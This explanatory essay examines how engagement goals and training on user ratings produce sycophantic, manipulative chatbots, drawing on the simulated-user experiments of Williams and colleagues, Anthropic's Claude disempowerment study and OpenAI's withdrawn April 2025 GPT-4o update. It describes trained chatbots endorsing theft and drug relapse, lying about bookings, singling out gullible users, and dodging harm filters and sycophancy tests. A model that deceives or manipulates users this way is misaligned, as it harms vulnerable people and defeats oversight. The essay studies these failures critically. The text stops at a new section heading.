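# Chatbot harm from company incentives and learned manipulation combined, and how to divide the blame

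## What the company wants, what training rewards and what the model learns

A chatbot is a computer program that converses in ordinary language. Most current chatbots run on a large language model, a neural network trained on an enormous amount of text to predict how a passage continues. People use chatbots for code and homework, and also for advice about love, illness and money. In these private conversations, a chatbot can harm users by flattering them, hiding bad news, taking their side in every quarrel or making them feel that nobody else will understand. The most common form of this harm is sycophancy, which means agreeing with, flattering or validating a user at the expense of the truth or the user's interest.

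Replies like these have two possible sources. First, the company may want something other than what is good for the user. This is usually engagement, which is the company's measure of how often, how long or how deeply people use a product. Second, training may produce behaviour that nobody at the company wanted, because it rewards the model for raising a score that only roughly reflects what the company intended. Both sources contribute in the cases that are hardest to judge.

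### From example replies to a reward signal

After its first training on text, a language model can continue a passage but does not reliably answer a question, so companies train it further. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, describes its method in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The model first learns from a broad set of good replies written by people or older models. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model produces replies to a prompt. Training software scores the replies and adjusts the model to make high-scoring ones more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The score is called the reward signal. OpenAI combines several signals, for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the reply, and the weight it gives each one shapes the model's behaviour.

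Nobody can write a rule that scores tact or good advice the way a game's rules set its score. As the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, developers instead ask people to compare replies and use their answers to build a reward model. This second model predicts people's preferences or reactions and scores replies during training. The procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

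The reward model's score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something that nobody can measure directly. Proxy gaming, which engineers mostly call reward hacking, means raising the proxy in ways that do not serve what it stands for. This can happen without any scheming by the model, because training strengthens any behavior that scores well, whatever the reason.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out the mathematics for an idealised case. Training there seeks the best trade-off between a high reward and staying close to the starting model, and the solution is a simple reweighting of each possible reply:

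new probability = old probability × e^(βr) ÷ Z

Here r is the reply's reward, β is the strength of the training pressure, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. If flattering replies tend to get higher rewards than honest ones, their share grows, and more pressure can make it grow further. A reply that the starting model would never give stays at zero probability. The pressure amplifies a bias already in the reward, a bias the reward model learned from the people whose preferences it predicts. In the computational experiments that accompany the proofs, Shapira and colleagues found that such biases were common and shifted the model's behaviour in every configuration they tried.

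### Why companies train on their users' reactions

Companies have traditionally paid raters to compare replies using written guidelines. They also have good reasons to use feedback from users, such as thumbs-up ratings or the decision to continue a conversation. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) lists three: this feedback is free for the company, it is closely tied to commercial success because satisfied users come back, and it lets a model adapt to each person's tastes. A more respectable reason is that professional raters may not want what ordinary users want.

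Engineers at Meta, the owner of Facebook, make that argument in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). They describe a reward model that predicts whether a user of the Meta AI chatbot will put a heart on a reply. Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart, but hearts were associated with retention. When the share of replies with a heart on a person's first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the person was still active in the second week were 8% higher. The engineers added the heart score to existing rewards for helpfulness and safety and ran an A/B test, which compares the behaviour of randomly chosen users of a new version with that of users of the old one. The version with the most weight on hearts collected 28% more of them.

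It also kept saying goodbye. People tend to leave a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, so in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average message to have one. The share of replies containing the word rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and in some conversations the chatbot said farewell at every turn. This is feedback gaming, which is proxy gaming where the proxy is user feedback. This mild case is instructive because Meta had no reason to want a chatbot that keeps ending conversations, which is bad for engagement too.

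With personal advice, the error can be more harmful. KIOS's *AI's a suck up* (2026) reports on a study in the journal *Science* by Myra Cheng, a doctoral student at Stanford, and colleagues. In disputes where an online community had judged the person asking to be in the wrong, 11 AI models sided with that person 51% of the time. The team also had 800 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a non-flattering AI. People trusted and preferred the flattering AI, although it left them less inclined to apologise.

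Ratings from a working product fit this. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined user feedback on Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions drew thumbs-up ratings at a higher rate than the average conversation. The rate was below average when users had visibly acted on the chatbot's words and regretted it, but above average when they had adopted a false belief, as one would expect if people cannot mark down a harm they have not noticed. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated better replies, so the figures do not prove that people prefer to be misled. The paper also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. Selecting replies by its score neither raised nor lowered the rate of disempowering ones by much. So a company that builds its reward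 model carefully can avoid much of the bias in raw ratings, though the model tested here did little to reduce disempowering replies.

### An invented case and two gaps

The company's goal and the reward signal come between a user's interest and the chatbot's reply, and something can go wrong at each step. For example, managers at a company that sells a chatbot by monthly subscription might want subscribers to return about three days a week, but not much more, because heavy users are expensive to serve and the managers want to avoid news stories about addiction. They might also want the chatbot to leave people's friendships alone. Together, these aims make up the company goal, which is what the company's decision-makers want the product to achieve, including the limits they want kept.

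The engineers cannot easily use "three days a week" as a training reward, because a return visit comes days after any particular reply and depends on many other things. Han and colleagues warn that retention is much harder to model than an immediate reaction. The engineers therefore collect thumbs-up ratings, build a reward model from them and train the chatbot to score higher on that model.

One subscriber has moved to a new city after a divorce. On a Friday evening he writes that he is thinking of ringing two old friends but is afraid of being a nuisance. He would be better off ringing them. If the chatbot encourages him, he needs some courage to follow the advice, and he leaves the reply unrated or gives it a thumbs-down. If it tells him that he need not put himself through that tonight and can always talk here instead, he is relieved and gives it a thumbs-up. He is what Williams and colleagues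 call a gameable user, someone who can be led by harmful means to give good ratings. After thousands of such evenings, the reward model scores the discouraging reply higher, although the managers never asked for this. Suppose that 5% of the starting model's replies to messages like his were discouraging, and that these now score two points higher than the rest. By the formula above, their share rises to 28% when β is 1 and to 74% when β is 2.

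The company-level gap is the difference between what is good for the user and what the company wants. In this story it is modest. The man might do best to use the chatbot a little less each month until he forgets to renew, while the company wants him to keep using it. The training-level gap is the difference between what the company wants and what the trained model does. This gap is wide, because the managers wanted his friendships left alone and the model talks him out of them.

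Real companies acknowledge something like each of these. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) rejects time spent as a measure of success, but says the company does watch whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that the product is useful. Often it will be, but a lonely person may also return daily because there is nobody else, and the count of visits looks the same. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) concedes that training can inadvertently teach behaviour inconsistent with the Model Spec, the document that sets out how the company's models should behave.

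The philosopher Benjamin Lange makes a similar distinction in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026), which traces engagement-serving replies to at least two sources. One is training with RLHF, which produces sycophancy however the company earns its money. The other is a business model that gives the company a further reason to steer users. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) had earlier distinguished two kinds of assistant that act at the user's expense, those that serve their developer and those that serve their own goals. The company-level gap matches the first kind. The training-level gap is a looser idea than the second, because it doesn't require the model to have goals.

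The two gaps do not divide the blame between the company and the machine, though, because people chose the thumbs-up ratings and had alternatives. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026), for instance, predicts several user behaviours over different periods instead of a single reaction, partly so that developers can spot gaming and train against it. Lange treats reliance on an imperfect satisfaction score as initially a failure of competence. It becomes a failure of loyalty once the company knows that the score misleads and leaves it alone because correcting it would reduce engagement. On that view, what the company knows can turn a training-level gap into a company choice, even if the model stays the same.

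### Three ways to the same reply

Suppose the managers had noticed that subscribers without friends renew for longest, and had told the engineers to reward whatever keeps them friendless. The reply that kept the lonely man at home would then be exactly what the company wanted. There would be no training-level gap, and the company would have chosen the harm.

A charity might offer the same chatbot for free and count it a success when somebody no longer needs the service. Its goal would then match the user's interest. If it trained the chatbot on thumbs-up ratings because they are cheap to collect, the man's relief on Friday evening could still produce the same reply. Training alone would have caused that harm, in the sense that no conflicting goal lay behind it, but the charity would still have chosen to train on ratings.

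The subscription company differs from both. It wanted regular visits, and manipulation was not part of that goal. But the goal may be why it trained on quick reactions instead of asking subscribers six months later how their lives were going, and why nobody looked closely at a new version that did well in its A/B test. The harm needed both causes if the company would have picked another signal or held back the launch without the commercial goal, and if training on a signal that captured the goal faithfully would have produced a chatbot that told the man to ring his friends. Outsiders can rarely tell from a chatbot's replies what a real company would have done under other circumstances.

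Two causes compound when together they do more harm than the sum of what each would do alone. In the extreme case, neither would have done any harm alone. Perhaps more often, a commercial goal alone makes a product slightly clingy, a flawed training signal alone makes it slightly flattering, and the two together produce a chatbot that talks people out of seeing their friends. The extra harm, which appears only when both causes are present, is called the interaction. Changes to the training itself can interact in a similar way. OpenAI suspected that this happened in the GPT-4o update it withdrew in April 2025, in which changes that had each looked beneficial may have made the model sycophantic when combined.

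When the company's goal and the chatbot's training cause harm by interacting, blame is hard to assign because neither one accounts for the harm alone. Nobody at the invented company wanted the chatbot to manipulate the man or wanted him to spend his Friday evening alone. But people set the goal of three visits a week, chose thumbs-up ratings as the training signal, and approved the launch. How should we divide the harm between the goal and the training in causal, legal and moral terms?

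## A chatbot trained on ratings learns to single out gullible users

To find out what training contributes apart from the company's goal, researchers can start with a well-behaved chatbot, train it on users' ratings, and see what changes. Williams and colleagues did this in November 2024 with simulated users, partly because training on the ratings of real people in distress could have hurt some of them.

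### Simulated users and rounds of training

The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that anyone can download and that already had safety training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, wrote about 130,000 opening situations in which a user wants help with something. A second copy of Llama played the user and rated the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10. In one setting its ratings were too unrealistic, so GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rated the replies instead.

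Real users sometimes give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but far more often they give no rating. The researchers imitated this by labelling the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth thumbs-down (ten of each out of 160) and dropping the rest. They then trained the chatbot on these examples, had the new version hold fresh conversations, and repeated the cycle until the ratings stopped rising. A company that retrained its chatbot every few weeks on the latest ratings would be doing much the same thing.

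The training method was Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, or KTO. Older methods learn from comparisons between replies, but a working product seldom yields these because the user sees only one reply. In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) showed how to learn from separate replies, each labeled good or bad, which are cheaper to collect and more plentiful. They modeled the method on prospect theory, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge gambles. People compare an outcome with a reference point, and each further step away from that point matters less than the one before. The typical person in Kahneman and Tversky's experiments weighed a loss about 2.25 times as heavily as an equal gain.

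KTO applies this to replies. For every labelled reply it calculates r, the logarithm of the reply's probability now divided by its probability before training. If the chatbot has become twice as likely to give the reply, r is about 0.69, and if it has become half as likely, r is about −0.69. The reference point z is the average of r over the replies the chatbot now tends to give. Training then tries to raise these values:

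value of a thumbs-up reply = a × σ(k(r − z))

value of a thumbs-down reply = b × σ(k(z − r))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, k sets its steepness, and the weights a and b let engineers count good or bad examples more heavily. The first value rises when a thumbs-up reply becomes more likely, and the second rises when a thumbs-down reply becomes less likely. The curve is flat at both ends, so replies near the reference point influence training most. The formula does not account for whether the user was right to be pleased.

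The manipulation in the experiment doesn't seem to come from a quirk of KTO, which is a respectable way to train a chatbot. In their own tests, Ethayarajh and colleagues found that it matched or beat a leading comparison-based method on models of 1 to 30 billion parameters. Williams and colleagues also saw similar manipulation, though it emerged more slowly and less reliably, with a simpler method that only imitates the best-rated conversations. They regard imperfect feedback as the root cause and expect stronger training methods to make the manipulation more effective.

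### What the chatbot learned in four settings

In the first set of runs, every user was gameable.

Users in the therapy setting describe a problem such as drinking, gambling or violence, say they want to give in to it, and rate the chatbot highly if it approves, so the chatbot learned to approve. One user, a pharmacist with a lottery habit, writes that she is thinking of taking medication from work and selling it to buy tickets. After training, the chatbot called her plan clever, told her she was only borrowing against future winnings, and advised her to watch the stock levels so that nobody would notice.

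In the booking setting, the chatbot tries to book a flight, hotel, restaurant table or event through a software tool that always fails, and the user cannot see the failure. Simulated users tended to give poor ratings to a chatbot that admitted the error, so it learned to avoid admitting it. Sometimes it said the booking had gone through, sometimes it questioned whether the trip was a good idea, and sometimes it kept asking for details as if it had not yet tried.

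In the advice setting, undecided users ask whether to try something like smoking or online bingo, and GPT-4o-mini estimates from the conversation how likely they are to go ahead. The researchers designed the setting so that users who go ahead enjoy it and may rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and users became much more likely to take the harmful step.

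The chatbot was sycophantic on political questions from the start. Training made it more so, until it agreed strongly with even the most extreme opinions of liberal, conservative, socialist and far-right users.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and then grew more extreme. This is a little surprising, because KTO can only strengthen replies that the chatbot happens to give, and the best-rated ones often went directly against its safety training. Repetition probably explains much of the change, because each round starts from the chatbot that the last one produced. Suppose that one reply in a thousand is harmful at first and that each round triples the odds of such a reply. After six rounds the share is 42%, and by then the chatbot is also giving worse replies that it would hardly ever have given at first. The researchers saw the same rise in three sizes of Google's Gemma-2, the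 largest more than three times the size of Llama-3-8B.

### Two users in a hundred

Anyone can fall for a lie about a booking, because nobody can see the failed attempt. But these runs have an obvious weakness in the therapy setting, where many people who tell a counsellor about their gambling would be grateful for a hard truth, and the chatbot would learn from their ratings to offer one. So the researchers divided the therapy users into "gameable" users, who still rewarded approval, and others, who rewarded replies that were kind but set limits. Each conversation opened with notes like those a chatbot with a memory keeps about a person. For gameable users, the notes mentioned a trait such as depending too heavily on the chatbot's advice.

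Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to harm them about as much as when they made up a much larger share. It behaved properly with the other 98%.

The researchers gave a chatbot they had trained with 10% gameable users two conversations with the same user history and the same message, word for word, but different notes about the user. He was a restaurant owner who had been off methamphetamine for three days. He was exhausted, feared losing his job and asked about the small amount left in his car. When the notes described him as overly dependent on the chatbot, it urged him to take the drug. When they described him as open to other ways of managing stress, it praised him for his three days off the drug and suggested exercise or meditation.

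Simple arithmetic explains why training ends up here. Let q be the probability, judging from the conversation so far, that a user is gameable. Suppose that approving of a bad plan raises the rating by G if the user is gameable and lowers it by L if not. Approval then pays on average when

q × G > (1 − q) × L

If G and L are equal, q has to be above one half. When 98 users in 100 object to having their bad plans approved, a chatbot that approves everyone's loses heavily, while one that approves no one's misses the higher ratings the other two would give. A chatbot scores highest if it can tell the two groups apart and approve bad plans only for the users who reward it. Its good behaviour with most users is therefore no sign of restraint, since their ratings rewarded good behaviour.

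Describing some users as gullible might have told the chatbot whom to target, so the researchers did further runs with equal numbers of gameable and other users. In one version the only clue was a favourite colour. Gameable users had lucky red armbands or red football boots, and the others painted seascapes or collected blue memorabilia. The chatbot learned to harm the users who liked red, and did so faster than when the notes mentioned gullibility. The researchers suspect that the word "gullible" had made it more careful at first. In another version the notes and opening messages were identical, so the chatbot could tell users apart only by how they answered. It made more mistakes, and its conversations were harmful in 75% of cases with gameable users and 20% with the others, who had never rewarded such replies. The chatbot therefore doesn't need a concept of a vulnerable person. It can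 use any feature that goes along with easily won ratings, and when the clues are poor it harms other users too.

Having only a small share of gameable users does little to protect a big product. In a forum post about the experiment, Williams and colleagues argue that the number of gameable examples probably matters more than their share, just as a language model can learn about Paris even though very little of its training text is about the city. If 2% of ratings come from gameable users, a company that collects a million ratings a month has 20,000 examples to learn from, while a start-up that collects a thousand has 20.

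Averages also hide the problem. Suppose that the trained chatbot gives harmful replies to gameable users 90% of the time and never to anyone else. The share of all replies that are harmful is

0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0 = 0.018

or 1.8%. A chatbot that gave every user a harmful reply 1.8% of the time would have the same average, though for a gameable user it would be fifty times safer. The average can even improve while things get worse. If the old version gave harmful replies to everyone 2% of the time, the new one looks like progress, although the risk to gameable users has gone up 45-fold. A reviewer who reads fifty randomly chosen replies from the new version has a 40% chance of finding nothing wrong with any of them. And an A/B test that tracks ratings would count the change as a success, because 98% of users are as satisfied as before and the rest are happier.

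### Why the remedies failed

Companies usually combine training on ratings with safeguards, so the researchers tested several. The first was to continue safety training throughout by mixing in examples from two public collections of safer and less safe replies, one made by Anthropic and the other at Peking University. Even when these examples made up as much as 75% of the training data, harmful behaviour fell only slightly in some settings and hardly at all in the therapy setting. The chatbot could do well on both kinds of data by answering safely where the safety examples applied and giving gameable users what they rewarded.

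Filtering looks more promising, because anyone reading the pharmacist's conversation can see that her thumbs-up should not count. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to identify harmful conversations and remove them before training. They gave it a plain instruction, a list of principles, or a five-point scale of harm with a strict cut-off. They also tried using the rejected conversations as thumbs-down examples. The filters often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best, and the benefits of two good ones did not add up when they were combined.

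The filter failed in two ways. In the therapy and political settings, the judge removed most of the harmful conversations. Among the mild ones that remained, slightly more harmful replies still got better ratings, and the chatbot extrapolated from that trend to replies far more harmful than any it had trained on. By the end, the judge was rejecting almost every therapy conversation. Deleting the worst conversations may therefore not be enough to make user feedback safe, though a company that saw its rejection rate climb towards 100% would at least have a warning.

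In the booking and advice settings, the judge missed much of the harm. For bookings, the researchers had told it that the user could not see the tool's error messages and that hiding an error was deception. The chatbot then stopped lying about bookings and instead talked users out of making them. In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, Carroll (2024), one of the two lead researchers, gives the example of a user who wants tickets for an international film festival. The chatbot says that reading subtitles through several films can be tiring and suggests starting with something shorter. This is arguably worse than the lie, which the user would have discovered on arriving at the festival, because someone who decides not to go may never learn that the booking system was down. Carroll compares the search for remedies to whack-a-mole, because as long as the ratings reward manipulation, suppressing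 one form of it leads to a subtler one.

Testing before release may not catch the problem. The researchers ran their trained chatbots through published tests for sycophancy and toxicity. The sycophancy tests check such things as whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user hints at a wrong one, or praises a poem more warmly when the user claims to have written it. Scores got slightly worse for chatbots trained in the therapy and political settings with only gameable users. With 2% gameable users in the therapy setting, they did not differ from the original model's. In the advice setting, sycophancy scores improved while the harmful advice got worse. Adding safety data in the therapy setting also improved the scores but did little to reduce the harm. This is especially dangerous because a company could take the better scores as proof that its safety training had worked.

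The tests fail here because they include no one who resembles a gameable user. A commenter on the forum post suggested running them with each user's stored notes included. One of the researchers replied that this would be affordable and would probably expose some of the harmful behaviour, but not all.

Reading the chatbot's reasoning did not help much either. The researchers gave a trained chatbot a private scratchpad and told it to examine its motives before answering. In almost every case it justified the harmful reply as good for the user. They then wrote a case meant to leave no room for this, in which thousands of doctors were certain that a man would die in agony if he took methamphetamine. Only one of twenty responses advised him against the drug, and in another the chatbot reasoned that the doctors were wrong and it was right. Williams and colleagues call this motivated reasoning,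 after the human habit of finding arguments for what we already want to do. Very occasionally the chatbot wrote openly in the scratchpad about exploiting the user's weakness, but a company searching for malice would mostly have found stated concern for the user. Neither kind of text can be assumed to show how the chatbot arrived at its reply, since a model's written reasoning often does not reflect what produced the answer.

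### Were the simulated users too easy to please?

The most serious objection to the experiment is that no people took part in it. A language model following instructions may reward bad advice far more consistently than real people would. The researchers admit that parts of the set-up are unrealistic, especially a booking tool that never works and harmful choices that reliably lead to better ratings. They say they wanted to show what can happen in plausible settings, not to estimate how often it happens.

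Their main reply, based on the 2% result, is that the simulation only has to describe a small minority of users who sometimes reward replies that are bad for them. There are ordinary reasons to expect such a minority. People like to hear that they are right. They rate a reply straight away, although its consequences may take months to appear. They cannot see everything the chatbot does on their behalf. A few may even reward bad behaviour on purpose.

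Williams and colleagues also cite an experiment with real people by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, published at about the same time. In that experiment, ordinary training on human feedback taught models to mislead the people checking their answers to factual and programming questions. A paid checker ought to be harder to exploit than a user who tells the model their name, history and worries, because the model usually knows nothing about the checker and can only use tricks that work on people in general.

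This reply makes it very plausible that gameable users exist and that training can exploit people's mistakes. It does not show that training could pick out the gameable minority from real ratings, which are rarer and much noisier than the simulated ones. A real user might approve of one flattering response, ignore a similar one, and press thumbs-down on a third because the app was slow. Companies also combine ratings with other rewards, which may or may not drown out a weak pattern. Real feedback can certainly be gamed, since a chatbot learned to keep saying goodbye when Meta's engineers used hearts as a reward. But that tactic worked on users in general and did little harm.

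### Ratings in real conversations with Claude

Better evidence about real users came in January 2026 from "Who's in Charge?", the study of Claude by Sharma and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic. They wanted to know how often a chatbot disempowers its users, which they defined as leading someone to hold less accurate beliefs, make value judgments that are not really their own, or act against their values. A transcript seldom shows what a person truly values, so they mostly measured the potential for such harm. For example, they rated a conversation as severe if Claude confirmed a user's delusion about a government plot.

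The main sample was 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025. A small Claude model first filtered out irrelevant ones, such as routine coding. A larger one graded the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe. Software then grouped and summarised similar cases so that the researchers could study patterns without reading private chats. On a test set, more than 95% of the model's grades were within one level of a human's. That is reasonable agreement, though a one-level difference can mean grading a severe case as moderate, or the reverse.

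Severe cases were rare. According to Anthropic's own summary of the study, about 1 in 1,300 conversations had the potential to severely distort a user's beliefs, 1 in 2,100 their value judgments, and 1 in 6,000 their actions. Mild cases were much more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations for each type. Conversations about relationships and lifestyle were the worst affected, and about 8% of them had moderate or severe potential of some kind. The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. In about 1 in 2,000 conversations, a user appeared to have adopted a false belief, and in about 1 in 5,500, a user appeared to have acted against their own values, often by sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it.

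If Claude's rate applied to a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of those conversations would have severe potential to distort beliefs.

The higher thumbs-up rates for conversations with moderate or severe potential come from a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025, and the pattern was the same across subjects. This supports the simulation's main assumption, that real ratings can favour replies that are bad for the user. The support is limited because people who leave ratings are not typical users. Each rating also applied to a whole conversation, so a user may have pressed thumbs-up for a well-written letter and paid no attention to the flattery around it.

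The Claude data also show a pattern that may reflect targeting, or may arise because people in a crisis ask for different things. About 1 conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, and the more vulnerable the user, the more often the conversation had disempowering potential. But desperate people are more likely to demand a verdict on their marriage, so a chatbot that treated everyone alike would still give them more verdicts. Sharma and colleagues did not rule this out with a comparison like the restaurant owner's case, in which his message stayed the same and only the notes about him changed.

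Anthropic stresses that users in these conversations mostly asked for what they got. They wanted to know whether they were wrong, or what to write to an ex-partner, and they accepted the answer with little resistance. That is a good reason not to see them all as victims of a scheming machine, but the training is still partly to blame. The simulated pharmacist also asked for approval, and the chatbot agreed because it had been trained on ratings. The original Llama would very probably have refused her.

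A company doesn't have to train on raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but the more carefully built reward model that Sharma and colleagues tested did little to change the rate of disempowering replies. They had a Claude model write 360 prompts designed to tempt a chatbot into taking over somebody's judgment, and collected 32 replies to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5. They then picked the reply the reward model scored highest from increasingly large sets of these replies. Larger sets create stronger pressure towards whatever the reward model favours. They also tested one selector that always chose a disempowering reply if there was one, and another that always avoided them. The first raised the rate sharply and the second lowered it sharply, so the test could have detected a strong preference in either direction.

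The reward model's steady rate is less reassuring than it looks. Choosing among 32 replies can only select something Claude would have written anyway, whereas Llama's worst behaviour built up over many rounds. The rate is also an average over all the prompts, so it could stay flat even if the reward model favoured bad replies for one kind of user and good replies for another.

The rate of disempowering potential in the rated conversations rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. Sharma and colleagues do not claim to know the cause. The new models may not fully explain the rise, which continued gradually for months. Users may also have become more willing to confide in a chatbot, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

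Neither study shows that training on ratings has taught a chatbot on the market to single out gullible users. Williams and colleagues showed that such training can teach a small model to do this with simulated users. Sharma and colleagues showed that disempowering conversations occur in a real product and that users often rate them well, but not that training on ratings caused them. Companies do train on such data. OpenAI, for example, used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train the GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025. To settle the matter, a company would have to train two versions of its chatbot, one with users' ratings and one without, and send both the same messages from people who differ only in how vulnerable they are. Any large AI company has the resources to do this.

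### An experiment with no company goal

The nearest thing to a company goal in the simulation is the therapy chatbot's instruction to help its patient. No managers want subscribers to come back, and nobody asked the chatbot to persuade anyone, unlike when researchers train a model to sell. The goal matches the user's interest, so there is no company-level gap. The set-up resembles the invented charity's free chatbot. All the harm falls in the training-level gap, between a chatbot that should help its patients and one that tells some of them to take drugs.

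The harm came from combining an effective training method with ratings that rewarded the wrong thing. Neither strong optimisation nor gameable users were enough to cause it alone. In the mixed runs, the same method, applied to the same chatbot in the same rounds, produced decent replies for users who rewarded such replies. And the original Llama, without this training, would mostly have treated gameable users well.

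The experiment cannot show what a commercial motive would have added, because the goal never varies. A company that wanted more visits might have chosen a signal that was easier to game, or ignored the judge's rising rejection rate because the ratings looked good. Measuring that effect would require running the same training under at least two company goals and comparing the resulting chatbots.

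## The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that flattered people so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. Unlike the simulated therapy chatbot, this was a commercial product, so both gaps could have contributed. OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. The case is unusually well documented, though most of the evidence comes from the company or people who worked there.

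GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model since May 2024. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of OpenAI's two accounts of the update.

### A new reward from thumbs-up ratings

OpenAI had trained GPT-4o on its users' preferences from early on. According to a Wall Street Journal report reprinted in Low (2025), *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, ChatGPT showed people two answers to the same question millions of times a day, and engineers trained the model on which one they picked. Staff called this LUPO ("local user preference optimization"). Early versions trained heavily this way hardly improved on internal tests of science and reasoning, but they did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where visitors vote between two models' answers. That success persuaded engineers to keep using the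 method, although some staff had warned that too much of it could make the model unsafe.

The April update added a reward signal built from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and brought in fresher data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Some invented numbers show how this could happen even though each change had looked fine when engineers tested it separately. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering reply one point below an honest one, while thumbs ratings score it two points above. If thumbs ratings carry a weight of w and the primary signal carries the rest, then

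advantage of flattery = 2w − (1 − w) = 3w − 1

When w is 0.3, the advantage is −0.1, so training still pushes slightly towards honesty and a test of the thumbs ratings alone would show little wrong. Suppose that better memory also helps the model tailor its compliments, which adds 0.2. The memory change alone would leave the advantage at −0.8, but combined with the thumbs ratings it brings the advantage to +0.1, and training starts to make flattery more common. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that this happened generally.

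Staff gave other explanations too. The teams that examined the update afterwards concluded that they had given too much weight to conversations that users liked, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report. In public comments collected by Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, Joanne Jang, then head of model behavior, said the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used feedback, and Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer, said the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects. A system message contains standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, and engineers can rewrite it in minutes. OpenAI first rewrote the message but then replaced the whole model, which suggests that much of the fault lay in the training.

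### Choosing the winner was a second round of optimisation

For the April update, engineers built many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different recipes. They kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety, and tried these on some users in A/B tests. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the replies of one version, which staff came to call HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

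Picking the winner of an A/B test works more like further training than like a check on it. Training favours the replies that score best, and managers then keep the model that scores best in the test. Both steps favour whatever pleases users, including flattery.

How much flattery the second step adds depends on how the candidates differ. Suppose that a model's result in the test is the sum of its usefulness and the appeal of its flattery, and that the two vary independently among the candidates, each along a bell curve. If managers pick the best result out of n candidates, the winner's flattery will on average exceed the typical candidate's by

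extra flattery = m × F² ÷ √(U² + F²)

Here F and U are the standard deviations of flattery and usefulness among the candidates, and m is how far above the mean the best of n random draws from a standard bell curve falls on average. For five candidates, m is 1.16. If F and U are both 1, the winner is 0.82 standard deviations more flattering than the typical candidate, even though nobody was looking for flattery. If U is halved, this rises to 1.04. OpenAI's finalists had all done well on the same intelligence tests, so they probably varied less in usefulness than the versions it started with, which would have given flattery more influence on the final choice.

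Picking one model out of five is a weak pressure compared with training, which compares an enormous number of replies, and managers can pick only from models the engineers have built. But this selection also pushes toward flattery, and it repeats. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year. If each had built on the last winner, and managers had picked from five such candidates every time, flattery would have risen by about four standard deviations even if training had added none.

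The A/B test might have exposed the problem if it had measured something that training had not rewarded. OpenAI's tests track thumbs ratings, preferences between two answers and patterns of use. HH had trained on thumbs ratings, and GPT-4o had long trained on preferences between answers. A model that has learned to get thumbs-ups by flattering people will also get them in the test. Return visits were a more independent measure, but people may also come back because the model flatters them.

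### The testers' warning

Before a launch, OpenAI also has experienced staff talk with the model and judge how it behaves, which it calls a vibe check. The Model Behavior team, which looked after ChatGPT's tone, thought HH pushed too hard to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team opened a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

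OpenAI describes a vaguer warning, in which some testers worried about a change in tone and style and said the model "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on tests. Overruling the testers would be worse if they had identified sycophancy than if they had only sensed a problem. Both accounts could be true if the team discussed sycophancy on Slack without putting it in the formal results. Either way, the idea can't have been new to the managers, since OpenAI concedes that its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while.

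The formal tests could not settle the matter because none of them measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly looked for harm that a malicious user might do with the model, rather than harm to an ordinary user whom the model flatters into a bad decision. OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance and on models that mirror their users, but their work was not part of the launch process. Its competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

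With good test scores and happy users, the managers launched the update despite the unease of a few colleagues. OpenAI has since described this as the wrong call. The decision was not absurd, since experts' hunches about what users want are often wrong, and companies run A/B tests partly to overrule them. But the testers were asking whether the replies were good for people, and the A/B test measured whether people liked them, so nobody could have answered the testers' question with more A/B data.

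### Four days in public

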